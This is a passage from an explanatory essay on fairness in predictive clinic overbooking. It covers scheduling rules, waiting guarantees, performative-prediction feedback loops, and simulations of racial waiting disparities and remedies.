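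| L+L, H, H | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 6.75 | 3 | about 0.4 | 1 |
| L, L, H+H | 13.5, 13.5, 0, 0 | 4 | 13.5 | 4 |

The two rules reverse the order of the first three schedules. A clinic that capped the gap at five minutes would have to reject the cheapest schedule and move the pair to the middle, which would make one H patient wait without helping the L patients. Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap shrinks because some people become worse off and nobody becomes better off. Somebody who thinks equality matters in itself might still see some good in it, but it achieves nothing if the aim is to help the patients who wait most.

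Capping gaps between groups may work better when the gaps are in access. *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling and Radiologist Workload* (Ambrosi, Bortolotto and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model for MRI scanners that limits how far each patient group's rejection rate can be from the average. Such a cap would stop a clinic from turning away only its likely no-shows. But the clinic could meet the cap by rejecting more of everyone else instead of fewer likely no-shows.

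The lexicographic ranking puts the clinic's lowest-cost schedule first, and in that schedule only the L patients wait. A rule that protects the worst-off individual can therefore leave the gap between groups, such as X and Y in the previous section, unchanged.

Lexicographic min-max would also make everybody else wait ten minutes longer to save the worst-off patient one minute, provided nobody else became the worst-off. Some researchers therefore limit the priority given to the worst-off. *Operational Research* (2023) describes a rule that favours the worst-off until the loss of efficiency becomes unacceptable, and then counts some people in an ordinary total instead. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), people get priority if they are within a chosen distance of the worst-off. Choosing that distance is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights in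 the schedule cost.

Ambrosi and colleagues found another limit when they used lexicographic min-max to schedule CT appointments at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Their optimiser evened out the radiologists' workloads while controlling how far each scan moved from the patient's preferred day. With more flexibility over dates, the average load of the busiest radiologist shift fell from 577 to 495 minutes, and moving scans by up to two days achieved most of the improvement. But when three-quarters of the scans were of the body, the rule balanced workloads well among the heavily loaded body radiologists and less well among the neuroradiologists. Ambrosi and colleagues suggest this happened because the neuroradiologists' scans had to fit into the remaining scanner time. The results also depend on whom the clinic is being fair to, since here the patients gave up their preferred dates to make staff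 workloads more equal.

### Guaranteeing a maximum wait

A waiting guarantee works like the minimum in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because it stops the optimiser from making anyone wait longer than a fixed limit. Bauerhenne and colleagues set a maximum wait for each patient, then minimise idle time and overtime. Their schedule must keep to these limits even if visits take the longest time planned for and the worst possible combination of patients attends. They tested it on CT records from a Munich hospital, using sessions of ten patients who all attended and a guarantee of 30 minutes. They compared it with schedules that minimise a weighted sum, in which a minute of idle time has a weight of 1.

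| Method | Patients waiting at most 30 minutes | Idle minutes before the last appointment | Overtime in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, waiting weight 0.00001 | 80% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Weighted sum, waiting weight 0.1 | 92% | 25 | 3.1 |
| 30-minute guarantee | 97% | 17 | 1.8 |
| Weighted sum, waiting weight 1 | 99.9% | 38 | 6.4 |

The guarantee did better than the weighted sum with a waiting weight of 0.1 on all three measures. It was not kept for every patient because some scans took longer than the planned maximum, which excluded the longest tenth of past scans. Cutting the guarantee from 30 minutes to 10 lowered the average wait from 10.9 to 2.7 minutes, but it raised total idle time from 38 to 57 minutes, and the guarantee was kept for only 91.5% of patients.

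*Equitable Appointment Scheduling at a Healthcare Clinic* (Chambers, Dada and colleagues, 2023) caps each patient's expected wait instead of the worst-case wait. In a model of a real clinic with no-shows and unpunctual patients, the cap cut the longest waits by 40% to 50% and also reduced the average wait. The session became only 1% to 2% longer than under a traditional cost formula.

People differ in how long they are willing to wait, so a single limit may be too loose for some and needlessly strict for others. Qi's *Mitigating Delays and Unfairness in Appointment Systems* (2017) measures how often and how far each patient's delay exceeds an acceptable threshold, and applies lexicographic min-max to the result. Shortening a long delay therefore improves the objective even when the delay stays above the threshold.

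The main failure of a guarantee is that it puts no penalty on waits below the limit. In the four-patient session, no schedule with one double-booked slot makes anyone wait more than 30 minutes, so a 30-minute guarantee excludes none of these schedules. If the clinic then minimises only idle time and overtime, it double-books the first slot, and the choice of pair does not change the objective value. But the L patients wait 18 minutes on average when the two H patients share that slot, and 7.5 minutes when the two L patients share it.

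*Appointment Scheduling and Routing in Healthcare* (Bauerhenne, 2024) reports a similar effect from adding individual no-show predictions. The model labels each patient as likely to come or not, and allows for a set number of wrong labels of each kind. In sessions of eight patients with 20% no-shows, the schedules kept waits within the guaranteed 30 minutes for at least 96% of patients. Compared with knowing only how many patients would miss their visits, perfect predictions cut total idle time from 13.2 to 12.2 minutes and overtime from 4.1 to 3.1, but raised the average wait of those who came from 7.2 to 11.2 minutes. Better predictions let the clinic pack the session more tightly, and the objective did not reward keeping waits well below the limit.

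A guarantee can also fail if the clinic expects too many no-shows. If it plans for three absences and only one patient is absent, the doctor has to see more patients than the worst case allowed for. Bauerhenne therefore recommends underestimating the no-show rate rather than overestimating it.

### Choosing a model by the schedules it produces

Clinics usually choose a prediction model by its accuracy and then feed its scores to an optimiser, an approach called "predict, then optimise". Decision-focused learning instead trains the model to improve the decisions that result from its scores. A simpler version trains several models in the usual way and keeps the one that leads to the best schedules.

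The two criteria can rank models differently, because many prediction errors don't change the schedule and a few change it a lot. In the four-patient example, the true no-show probabilities are 50% for each L and 10% for each H. Model P predicts 35% for both L patients and 30% for both H patients, an average error of 17.5 percentage points. It still ranks the L patients highest, so the optimiser pairs them. Model Q predicts 50% and 18% for the L patients and 10% and 20% for the H patients. Its average error is smaller, at 10.5 points, but it ranks an H patient second, so the optimiser pairs an L with an H. This raises the true schedule cost from 0.95 to 1.55.

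Ambrosi and colleagues found a mild case of this in August 2026. They predicted how long CT scans and radiologists' reports would take, using 26,945 examinations. They then measured each model's regret, which is

(cost with the model's predictions − cost with the true durations) / cost with the true durations

Both costs come from applying the schedule to the true durations. A regret of 0.15 means the schedule was 15% worse than it would have been with perfect foresight.

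| Model | Average error for scans (minutes) | Average error for reports (minutes) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 5.47 | 19.16 | 0.22 |
| CatBoost | 4.12 | 15.87 | 0.17 |
| XGBoost | 4.12 | 16.02 | 0.15 |

CatBoost and XGBoost both combine many small decision trees. CatBoost predicted reporting times best of all the models tested and was among the best for scan times, but XGBoost produced better schedules. The difference is small, and it rests partly on durations that Ambrosi and colleagues sampled from similar past cases, because nobody can observe how long a different radiologist would have taken over the same scan. The result still supports testing a score inside the scheduling system before choosing it.

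This can't repair a bad objective, because regret is measured with the same objective. The four-patient schedules used exactly correct probabilities, so their regret was zero, and the L patients still did all the waiting. If the clinic thinks that outcome is unfair, a model with lower regret will reproduce it more reliably. The regret that Ambrosi and colleagues measured reflects fairness to the radiologists only because their objective already included it.

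### Lotteries and compensation

When somebody has to take the bad slot, a clinic can draw lots. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) applies the lexicographic idea to lotteries by choosing the probabilities that make the lowest expected benefit as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A lottery can do better for the worst-off than any fixed schedule. If the lottery has the two H patients share the last slot in 5 of every 14 sessions and the two L patients share it in the other 9, everyone has an expected wait of 4.8 minutes. Under any fixed schedule with three slots, the longest expected wait is at least 7.5 minutes.

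With all weights at 1, however, the lottery raises the average schedule cost from 0.95 to 1.55 and total expected waiting from 7.5 to 13.5 minutes per session, because two H patients are much more likely to collide. After the draw, somebody may still wait half an hour. A patient who visits every month would get a fair share of good and bad slots over time, but for someone who comes once, the lottery equalises only the risk of a bad slot. This seems to me the clearest form of the trade-off, since the clinic accepts more waiting in total to distribute it more equally.

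Compensation keeps the schedule unchanged and pays the people the schedule burdens. Airlines also overbook, and when too many passengers turn up for a US flight, the airline has to ask for volunteers before it can refuse anyone a seat. It offers money or vouchers, and usually raises the offer until enough people accept. The passengers who give up their seats are mostly those who mind least, and the airline could not have identified them by predicting who would turn up.

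A clinic could do the same when both patients in a shared slot arrive, by offering a voucher to whoever agrees to go second. With the L pair last, both arrive in a quarter of sessions, so a $20 voucher would cost an average of $5 per session. Asking for volunteers in advance would work less well because reliable patients might take the offer, and two H patients would both arrive 81% of the time.

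Payments also make the weight on waiting a real expense for the clinic, which gives it a reason to avoid collisions. But poorer patients may accept a small voucher because they need the money, even when waiting is very hard on them. If they also have the highest no-show scores, they would still do most of the waiting, although they would be paid for it and could refuse.

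## Feedback models: when the schedule changes the behaviour it predicts

The models so far treat a patient's show probability as fixed. An L patient comes half the time, however long they waited on earlier visits. But someone who has spent half an hour in a crowded waiting room might be less willing to come back. The clinic would then record more missed visits, retrain its model on them and double-book the patient more often.

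### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Their first example is a bank that predicts an elevated risk of default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, and training looks for the model with the lowest average error on it. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on which model is in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when an institution acts on that model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

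PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data used to test them, so the usual training methods don't minimise this quantity. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution.

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the data that this model produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each model tested on the data that it would itself produce.

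*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) relates stable and optimal points to equilibria in game theory. Stable points correspond to Nash equilibria, where each side's choice is the best reply to the other's, and optimal points correspond to Stackelberg equilibria, where one side commits first, anticipating the other's response.

### A clinic that lowers its own attendance

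In an invented clinic, the optimiser gives a group of patients longer waits when their show probability, s, is lower. Their average wait is 30(1 − s) minutes. With no waiting, 80% of the group would come, and each minute of waiting takes one percentage point off attendance in the next period:

next s = 0.80 − 0.01 × wait = 0.50 + 0.3s

The clinic starts with a score of 0.75 and retrains its model after each period.

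| Period | Show probability in the model | Average wait (minutes) | Attendance that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 7.5 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.725 | 8.25 | 0.718 |
| 3 | 0.718 | 8.5 | 0.715 |
| Eventually | 0.714 | 8.6 | 0.714 |

The loop settles at 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. At that point the score exactly matches attendance, so an auditor comparing the two would find no error, even though the schedule has cut attendance from 80% to 71%. The clinic can't detect this from its records alone, because they contain no period in which the group didn't have to wait.

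The feedback also widens differences between groups. If 90% of a second group would attend when there is no wait, the same loop settles at 85.7% attendance for them. The attendance gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 14, and the first group waits twice as long as the second (8.6 minutes against 4.3).

If each minute of waiting lowers attendance by four percentage points instead of one, the rule becomes next s = 1.2s − 0.4, with a minimum of zero. Attendance then falls from 0.75 to 0.50, then 0.20, then zero. At that point the model predicts that nobody will come and nobody does, so the score is again exactly right. Any real clinic would step in long before this, and the effect of waiting is unlikely to be linear. But a manager who judged the model only by its accuracy would have no reason to step in.

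### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem says when retraining is sure to reach a stable point. It depends on three numbers.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Sensitivity | The most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model |
| γ | Strong convexity | The least curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error must rise as the model moves away from its best value |
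| β | Smoothness | The most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the model or the data |

They measure shifts in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if probability were a pile of soil. If

ε < γ/β

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

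A one-unit shift in the data moves the retrained model by at most β/γ, and a one-unit move in the model shifts the data by at most ε. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies a change by at most εβ/γ, so changes shrink towards zero if this factor is less than 1.

For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1. The first clinic's sensitivity is 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. Its distance from the stable point shrinks by 70% at each retraining, from 0.036 to 0.011 to 0.003. The second clinic's sensitivity is 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, which is above the threshold, so the guarantee does not apply.

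The condition can't be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge whenever ε is above γ/β. It can still converge, as in the second clinic, where attendance settles at zero because it can't fall any further. Convergence therefore shows only that the predictions have stopped changing, and the clinic may have lost all its patients by then.

They also simulated a credit-scoring system in which applicants adjusted features such as their number of credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot. The model was a logistic regression whose penalty on large coefficients makes the loss strongly convex. Logistic regression is also the most common method in the 52 no-show publications that Flagel discusses. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose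 loss is generally not convex in their parameters.

A more important limitation for clinics is that the theory assumes a model produces the same data whenever it is used, regardless of what happened before. In the invented loop, attendance would return to 80% as soon as the clinic stopped making the group wait. But real patients may remember the waits or have found another doctor.

### The best prediction can be the worse schedule

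In the first clinic, performative risk is lowest at a score of 0.875, not at the stable score. A score of 0.875 gives the group a wait of 3.75 minutes, and 76% of them attend. The score is then 11 percentage points too high, but the average squared error is 0.194, down from 0.204 at the stable score, because outcomes are easier to predict when attendance is further from 50%. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) finds more generally that when a decision-maker reacts to a forecast, the optimal forecast may be biased even under squared error.

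The bias helps patients here only by luck. In a group where 50% would come if there were no wait, the stable score is 0.286 and the optimal score is 0.125. Moving from the stable score to the optimal one would lengthen the group's wait from 21 to 26 minutes and lower its attendance from 29% to 24%, and this drop in attendance would make the forecaster more accurate.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. In the first clinic, the bound is 0.3 and the actual distance is 0.16. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a February 2026 survey, describes the stable point as a good approximation to the optimal one under certain assumptions. It also notes that there can be several stable points, so a clinic's long-run attendance could depend on the score it started with. But all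 of these results are about prediction error, and in the clinic that collapses, a score of zero is both stable and optimal, with no error.

Stricter tests of calibration don't solve this problem. A predictor is multicalibrated if its probabilities match observed rates within many overlapping groups as well as overall. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be multicalibrated on the data that results from its use and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is its average loss on that data. For example, if people's probability of attending always becomes whatever the model predicts, every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but a prediction of 50% has the largest average squared error.

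Feedback also complicates decision-focused learning, which judges a model by the schedules it produces. To score a schedule it didn't use, the clinic needs to know what would have happened under it. The clinic can reuse its records for this if attendance doesn't depend on the schedule. Otherwise, the records show who came back after a 30-minute wait, but not whether those people would have come back without one. *Aligning Learning and Endogenous Decision-Making* (2025) points out that existing end-to-end training doesn't work in this situation. It proposes training the model to account for how good the resulting decisions are, then choosing the decision with the best lower bound on its value. A clinic using this approach might avoid schedules whose effect on later attendance is very uncertain.

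### Self-fulfilling prophecies

A model can do harm the first time a clinic uses it, without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited go untreated and die sooner, as the model predicted. The difference in survival between the two groups grows, so the model's discrimination stays good.

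Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature. Before the model is introduced, either everybody or nobody receives the treatment. Afterwards, only patients whose predicted probability is above a cut-off receive it. The researchers prove that if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely for both kinds of patient, the AUC can't fall.

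Double-booking fits this setting if the "treatment" is a shared slot and the outcome is missing the next visit. Suppose a clinic that has never overbooked has two groups of equal size, with attendance of 80% and 90%. It starts to double-book the first group, whose attendance falls to 71.4%, as in the loop above. Patients in the second group don't wait, so their attendance stays at 90%. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.65, which would look like an improvement to somebody monitoring the model, although the only change is that more patients are missing their visits.

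The AUC can also rise when a change does good. Suppose the clinic used to double-book everybody and now spares the reliable group. If that group's attendance improves, the AUC rises. Whether a change is harmful depends on what the clinic did before, whether the outcome is desirable and which way the AUC moved, and van Amsterdam and colleagues list the harmful combinations. Their numerical experiments show that harm can occur without extreme treatment effects and can come with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1.

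Calibration is more informative, but only until the model is retrained. They prove that a model that is calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for each kind of patient, either the treatment stayed the same or it had no effect. In the double-booking example, the first group has a no-show score of 20%, but 28.6% of its patients now miss their visits. An increase in missed visits suggests that the schedule is doing harm, although bad weather or a bus strike could also cause it. Once the clinic retrains the model, the score becomes 28.6% and the warning disappears. The clinic should therefore check whether the score was too low or too high before retraining.

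The proofs cover only that simple setting, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave continuous risk factors and mixed past policies to later work. Their practical advice seems sound even without proofs for those cases. They criticise American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI because those plans focus on predictive performance. They recommend randomly giving the model to some caregivers and not to others, and comparing their patients' outcomes. For a no-show score, those outcomes would have to include waiting and later attendance.

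### When successful outreach hides the risk

The opposite loop begins when a clinic uses the score to help people. Suppose 40% of patients without transport miss their visits, compared with 20% of everyone else. The clinic offers the patients without transport free rides, and their no-show rate drops to 20%. When the clinic retrains its model on the new records, lack of transport no longer predicts missed visits, so both groups get the same score. The clinic then stops the rides, and the rate goes back to 40%. After the model is retrained again, the clinic restarts the rides.

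Perdomo and colleagues give a simplified version of this cycle. The outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With repeated retraining, the model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

The rides removed the whole difference in attendance between the two groups. With equal numbers in each group, this lowered the model's AUC from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, so the outreach looks like a failure when judged by discrimination. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a clinic might withdraw a beneficial policy because its model seems to have stopped working.

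Flagel describes the same problem in systems where a score for missed care feeds into a model of a patient's medical risk. The better the outreach works, the weaker the link between the score and poor health becomes, so a naively retrained model makes predictions as if missed care no longer mattered. He proposes randomising who receives the outreach and including that assignment in the model.

In the transport example, the clinic could offer rides to 900 of 1,000 patients without transport and leave out 100 at random. About 180 of the 900 and 40 of the 100 would miss their visits. A model that didn't account for the rides would estimate a 22% risk for the whole group (220 misses in 1,000), and transport would appear to barely matter. Including the rides in the model would give estimates of 40% without a ride and 20% with one.

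Withholding rides from 100 patients to measure the effect causes about 20 extra missed visits, and the estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way on a 20-point effect. Withholding them from half the patients would shrink the margin to about 5.5 points but cause about 100 extra missed visits. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) finds a general trade-off of this kind, in which more aggressive interventions improve outcomes but make a model trained on the results generalise worse. A clinic that can't afford rides for everyone can allocate the rides it has by lottery, which helps as many patients as before and also lets the clinic measure the effect.

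Few systems learn from their own interventions. Only three of the studies that Flagel examined involved systems that did: a trial with 60 patients, a maternal health programme in India, and a one-off experiment with reminder messages. None of the systems kept learning in routine practice.

Naive updating can also produce too many false alarms. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier research on models that train on cases they have already influenced. When people relied too heavily on such a model's predictions, its false positive rate rose after retraining. In a clinic, a false positive is a patient whom the model marks as a likely no-show but who comes.

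### Patrols that find the crime they look for

The better-known feedback loop in predictive policing works differently. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it with coloured balls in an urn. A police force has one officer and two areas, each with its own colour. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. The mix of colours represents the force's estimate of where crime happens.

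If the two areas have the same crime rate, the estimate settles at a random value rather than an even split, and the distribution of that value depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If one area has a rate of 10% and the other 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second. Each visit can add evidence only about the area visited, so a small lead keeps growing.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 10% area 46.4% of the patrols, close to its 47.6% share of the crime. The error is larger when the areas differ more. For two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.36 drug incidents a day, the formula gives 66% of patrols to the first, which has 61% of the crime.

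Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discovered crimes. If one of two areas gets 90% of the patrols, the force leaves each crime discovered there out of the data with probability 90%, and each crime discovered in the other area with probability 10%. This cancels the effect of the extra visits. They applied the correction to the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing program, in simulations based on Oakland records. The program's patrol shares had varied widely from run to run, but with the correction they stayed around the correct share, though with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that both discovered and reported crimes reflect true crime rates, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

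In the urn model, crime stays the same and only the records are wrong, so a police force can correct its estimates by reweighting the records. The clinic's patients really have stopped coming, and its records show this accurately, so reweighting wouldn't fix its loop and it has to change the schedule instead.

When businesses use forecasts to set limits on sales or stock, the resulting feedback loops involve both records and customer behaviour. *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* (2025) describes the "spiral-down effect" in airlines. An airline reserves seats for high-fare tickets based on past sales. Some travellers who would have paid the high fare buy the cheap seats still available, so high-fare sales fall. The airline then forecasts less high-fare demand, reserves fewer seats for it and sells even fewer high-fare tickets. In shops and warehouses, sales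 records omit the demand that goes unmet when stock runs out. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) shows how a standard forecasting model then keeps lowering the stock level, though it adds that a real inventory manager would overrule such forecasts.

A clinic has a similar gap in its records if its optimiser turns away likely no-shows, as the most profitable schedules in Zeng and colleagues' model do. Patients who never get an appointment can't improve their attendance records, so their old missed visits keep their scores high even if they have since bought a car or moved closer to the clinic.

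### Do long waits cause later no-shows?

The clinic loop works only if patients who wait a long time are less likely to come back, and there is little direct evidence on that. In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani says only that a bad experience in the waiting room "may" reduce engagement and lead to more no-shows.

Nguyen (2017), in *Exploring the Association Between Patient Waiting Time, No-Shows and Overbooking Strategy*, simulated a feedback loop at a family clinic, in which more no-shows lead to more overbooking, then longer waits, then more no-shows. The simulation assumes that longer waits cause no-shows, so it can show the consequences of that effect but not whether the effect exists. Nguyen raised patients' no-show probability when their extra wait passed a tolerance threshold, and tried different sizes for the increase because observational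 studies that measured it were lacking.

Evidence may be lacking partly because researchers usually study no-shows and waiting-room times separately, as *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* observes. Long waits do make dental patients less satisfied and less inclined to return, but people don't always act on such intentions.

The closest large study of actual attendance is about visit length. *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* (2025) followed 28,090 patients from one appointment to the next at 14 Texas clinics. Each extra 15 minutes scheduled for the earlier visit was associated with 10% lower odds of missing the next one. For a patient with a 20% risk, that would mean a risk of about 18%.

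This makes it more plausible that one visit affects the next, but only slightly. The study measured the time booked with the clinician, not the time in the waiting room. It was also observational, so it can't show that longer visits reduce no-shows, despite its title. Clinics may book longer visits for patients with more serious problems, who have more reason to return. The data included no diagnoses, so the study used the number of past visits as a rough substitute for health. The association was also small compared with the differences by race and insurance. Black patients had 49% higher odds of missing a visit than White patients, and uninsured patients had 47% higher odds than those with private insurance.

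Much more evidence exists on the delay between booking and appointment, which some studies also call waiting time. Jad and colleagues report that longer delays were associated with more missed visits in several studies. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* found the same in 161,822 appointments at children's clinics in West Virginia, where the delay was among the main factors. One exception is *Evaluation of Patient No-Shows in a Tertiary Hospital*, which covers 1.25 million appointments in Korea and found the highest no-show rate, 8.1%, for those booked less than eight days ahead. That comparison doesn't adjust for other differences, such as the type of visit.

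These results can't be used as evidence about the effect of waiting-room delays. A patient with a distant appointment has more time to forget it, recover or find another doctor, none of which happens during a half-hour wait at the clinic. Overbooking could therefore raise attendance by making appointments earlier while lowering it by crowding waiting rooms.

*Effects of Rescheduling on Patient No-Show Behavior in Outpatient Clinics* reports that, among new patients whose appointments the clinic hadn't moved, a delay one week shorter lowered the no-show probability by 1.3 percentage points. For a rough comparison, suppose overbooking shortens the delay by a week and adds 8.6 minutes in the waiting room, as in the first invented clinic. Attendance would then fall overall only if each extra minute of waiting reduced attendance by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The invented loop used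 a full point per minute, but nobody knows the real figure.

The two effects probably also affect different people. The same study found that the delay had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on follow-up patients. Unlike new patients, they have already sat in the clinic's waiting room. Overbooking could therefore attract new patients by offering earlier dates, while deterring existing patients who keep getting the shared slots.

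A clinic that already double-books could measure the missing effect from its own records, without making anybody wait longer than they already do. When two patients share a slot, whether one has to wait depends partly on whether the other turns up, which has little to do with the first patient's own reliability. The clinic could compare how often patients kept their next appointment after the other patient turned up with how often they kept it after the other patient didn't. It would need to compare patients with similar scores on similar days, since snow or a transport strike could affect both people in the slot.

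## Simulations on clinic records: the size of the disparity and the cost of removing it

The example with invented groups X and Y showed how a racial gap in waiting can arise, but its numbers were arbitrary. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris, Blount, Lu and Santoro estimated the gap for a real clinic's patients and tested several ways to remove it. Most of the evidence on the size of this effect comes from their work.

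### One clinic, 40,000 appointments

The records came from a large outpatient specialty clinic on the US East Coast. They cover about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's *Study*, a news article about the research. Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) reports that about 60% of the clinic's patients were White, 30% were Black and 10% were from other groups. The research compares Black patients with all other patients.

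The standard method in the study by Samorani and colleagues is predictive overbooking. A machine-learning model estimates each patient's probability of showing up from past no-shows, details such as the day of the week, and socio-economic information such as zip code, marital status and employment. The study found that the clinic's Black patients waited about 30% longer than its other patients under the schedules with the lowest schedule cost.

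The waits are almost certainly calculated rather than measured. Comparing five scheduling methods on the same patients means working out how long each patient would have waited under each method, since a real visit can follow only one schedule. The calculation needs a schedule, a visit length and either attendance records or probabilities of attendance.

The study's simulations suggest that Black patients would wait about 30% longer on average if this clinic booked its patients with a standard predictive system. Some of the coverage claims more than this. Healthcare Brew writes that a scheduling algorithm at the clinic "forced" Black patients to wait up to 30% longer, which presents a simulated result as an observed one. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, extends the 30% to doctors' offices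 and other healthcare facilities in general.

Actual waits could be longer or shorter than the calculated ones. A receptionist might call in whoever arrived first, or a doctor who is running behind might shorten the next few visits. *Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* analysed records of 42,795 patients at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, from 2018 to 2021. The chance of spending more than an hour in the waiting room varied with family income, the number of caregivers and the time of day. The study did not test overbooking, so it can't confirm the 30%, but it suggests that a gap in a clinic's recorded waits could have causes other than the optimiser.

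A percentage is also a poor measure of how serious the harm is. A 30% longer wait means an extra 1.5 minutes if other patients wait 5 minutes, and an extra 12 if they wait 40. The percentage depends on the weights in the schedule cost. In the earlier example with two reliable and two unreliable patients, the gap almost vanished when idle time and overtime were weighted heavily enough. Shanklin and colleagues, who give the fullest comparison of the remedies, report one figure for each method and don't state the weights they used.

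### Four remedies compared

Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original study, report its results as follows. The loss is how much schedule quality falls compared with the standard method, and a lower schedule cost means higher quality.

| Method | Waiting disparity | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive overbooking | about 30% | none |
| No individual predictions | none | 14% |
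| Predictions without socio-economic inputs | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | not significant | 1% |

Without individual predictions, the clinic assigns every patient its overall show rate, so the gap disappears. The gap might return if the clinic filled the slots in another way that correlates with race, such as by giving the leftover times to people who can only phone after work.

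The 14% loss comes from not knowing which patients are likely to come. In the example with two reliable and two unreliable patients, choosing the shared pair at random raises the schedule cost by 72% when all the weights are equal. Real patients probably differ less than those four, which would explain the smaller loss. Samorani and Harris (2019), in *The Impact of Probabilistic Classifiers on Appointment Scheduling with No-Shows*, had already found that small gains in prediction greatly reduce the schedule cost. They measured prediction by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, and checked their results on records from an outpatient clinic.

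#### Why deleting inputs fails

Dropping the socio-economic inputs removes about two-thirds of the gap. The rest remains because the model still uses patients' attendance histories, which correlate with race and can restore much of the deleted information. Suppose that 30% of patients have trouble with transport and miss 40% of their visits, while the others miss 10%. Even if the clinic deletes all its transport data, a patient who has missed two of five past visits has a 67% chance of having transport trouble. The best estimate of that patient's no-show risk for the next visit is about 30%, compared with 19% for the average patient.

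A clinic could delete the history as well, but past behaviour is one of the strongest predictors. The more inputs the clinic deletes, the closer it gets to having no individual predictions and losing the full 14%. Deleting inputs also makes the scores less accurate for everybody, including the patients whose risk was measured correctly before.

#### Why the two objectives differ

Both objectives keep the full predictions, but the race-aware one protects the racial group expected to wait longest, while the race-unaware one protects the individuals expected to wait longest.

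In an invented clinic session, four patients must fit into three half-hour slots, so two have to share. J and K are Black, with show probabilities of 0.60 and 0.70. M and N are White, with show probabilities of 0.72 and 0.90. A minute of the doctor's idle time or overtime counts half as much as a minute of patient waiting. The schedule with the lowest weighted total of these minutes puts J and K together in the last slot. The table compares it with a schedule that swaps K and M, and gives average waits for patients who come.

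| Sharing the last slot | Schedule cost | Black patients' wait (minutes) | White patients' wait (minutes) | Longest individual wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J and K | 0.880 | 9.7 | 0 | 10.5 |
| J and M | 0.904 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |

The swap nearly halves Black patients' average wait. It adds only 2.7% to the cost because M is almost as likely as K to stay at home. The race-aware objective therefore selects the schedule with J and M. A rule based on individual patients' waits would prefer J and K, because J waits slightly longer when sharing the slot with M. That rule would treat the swap as moving the same nine-minute wait from K to M.

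This helps explain why the race-unaware objective left a gap of 8%. It protects whoever is worst off, so group averages can still be unequal. Samorani and colleagues count the remaining gap as a failure, but Shanklin and colleagues describe the same results as largely avoiding the trade-off between fairness and efficiency.

The claims for the race-aware objective have become slightly more modest over time. In a press release from the Black Women's Health Imperative (BWHI, 2019), whose president co-wrote the study, Samorani said that removing the disparity "comes at no cost". The later figure is a 1% loss, and the remaining disparity, though not necessarily zero, is too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, a 1% loss is very small if it holds up elsewhere.

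### Whether to change the prediction or the optimiser

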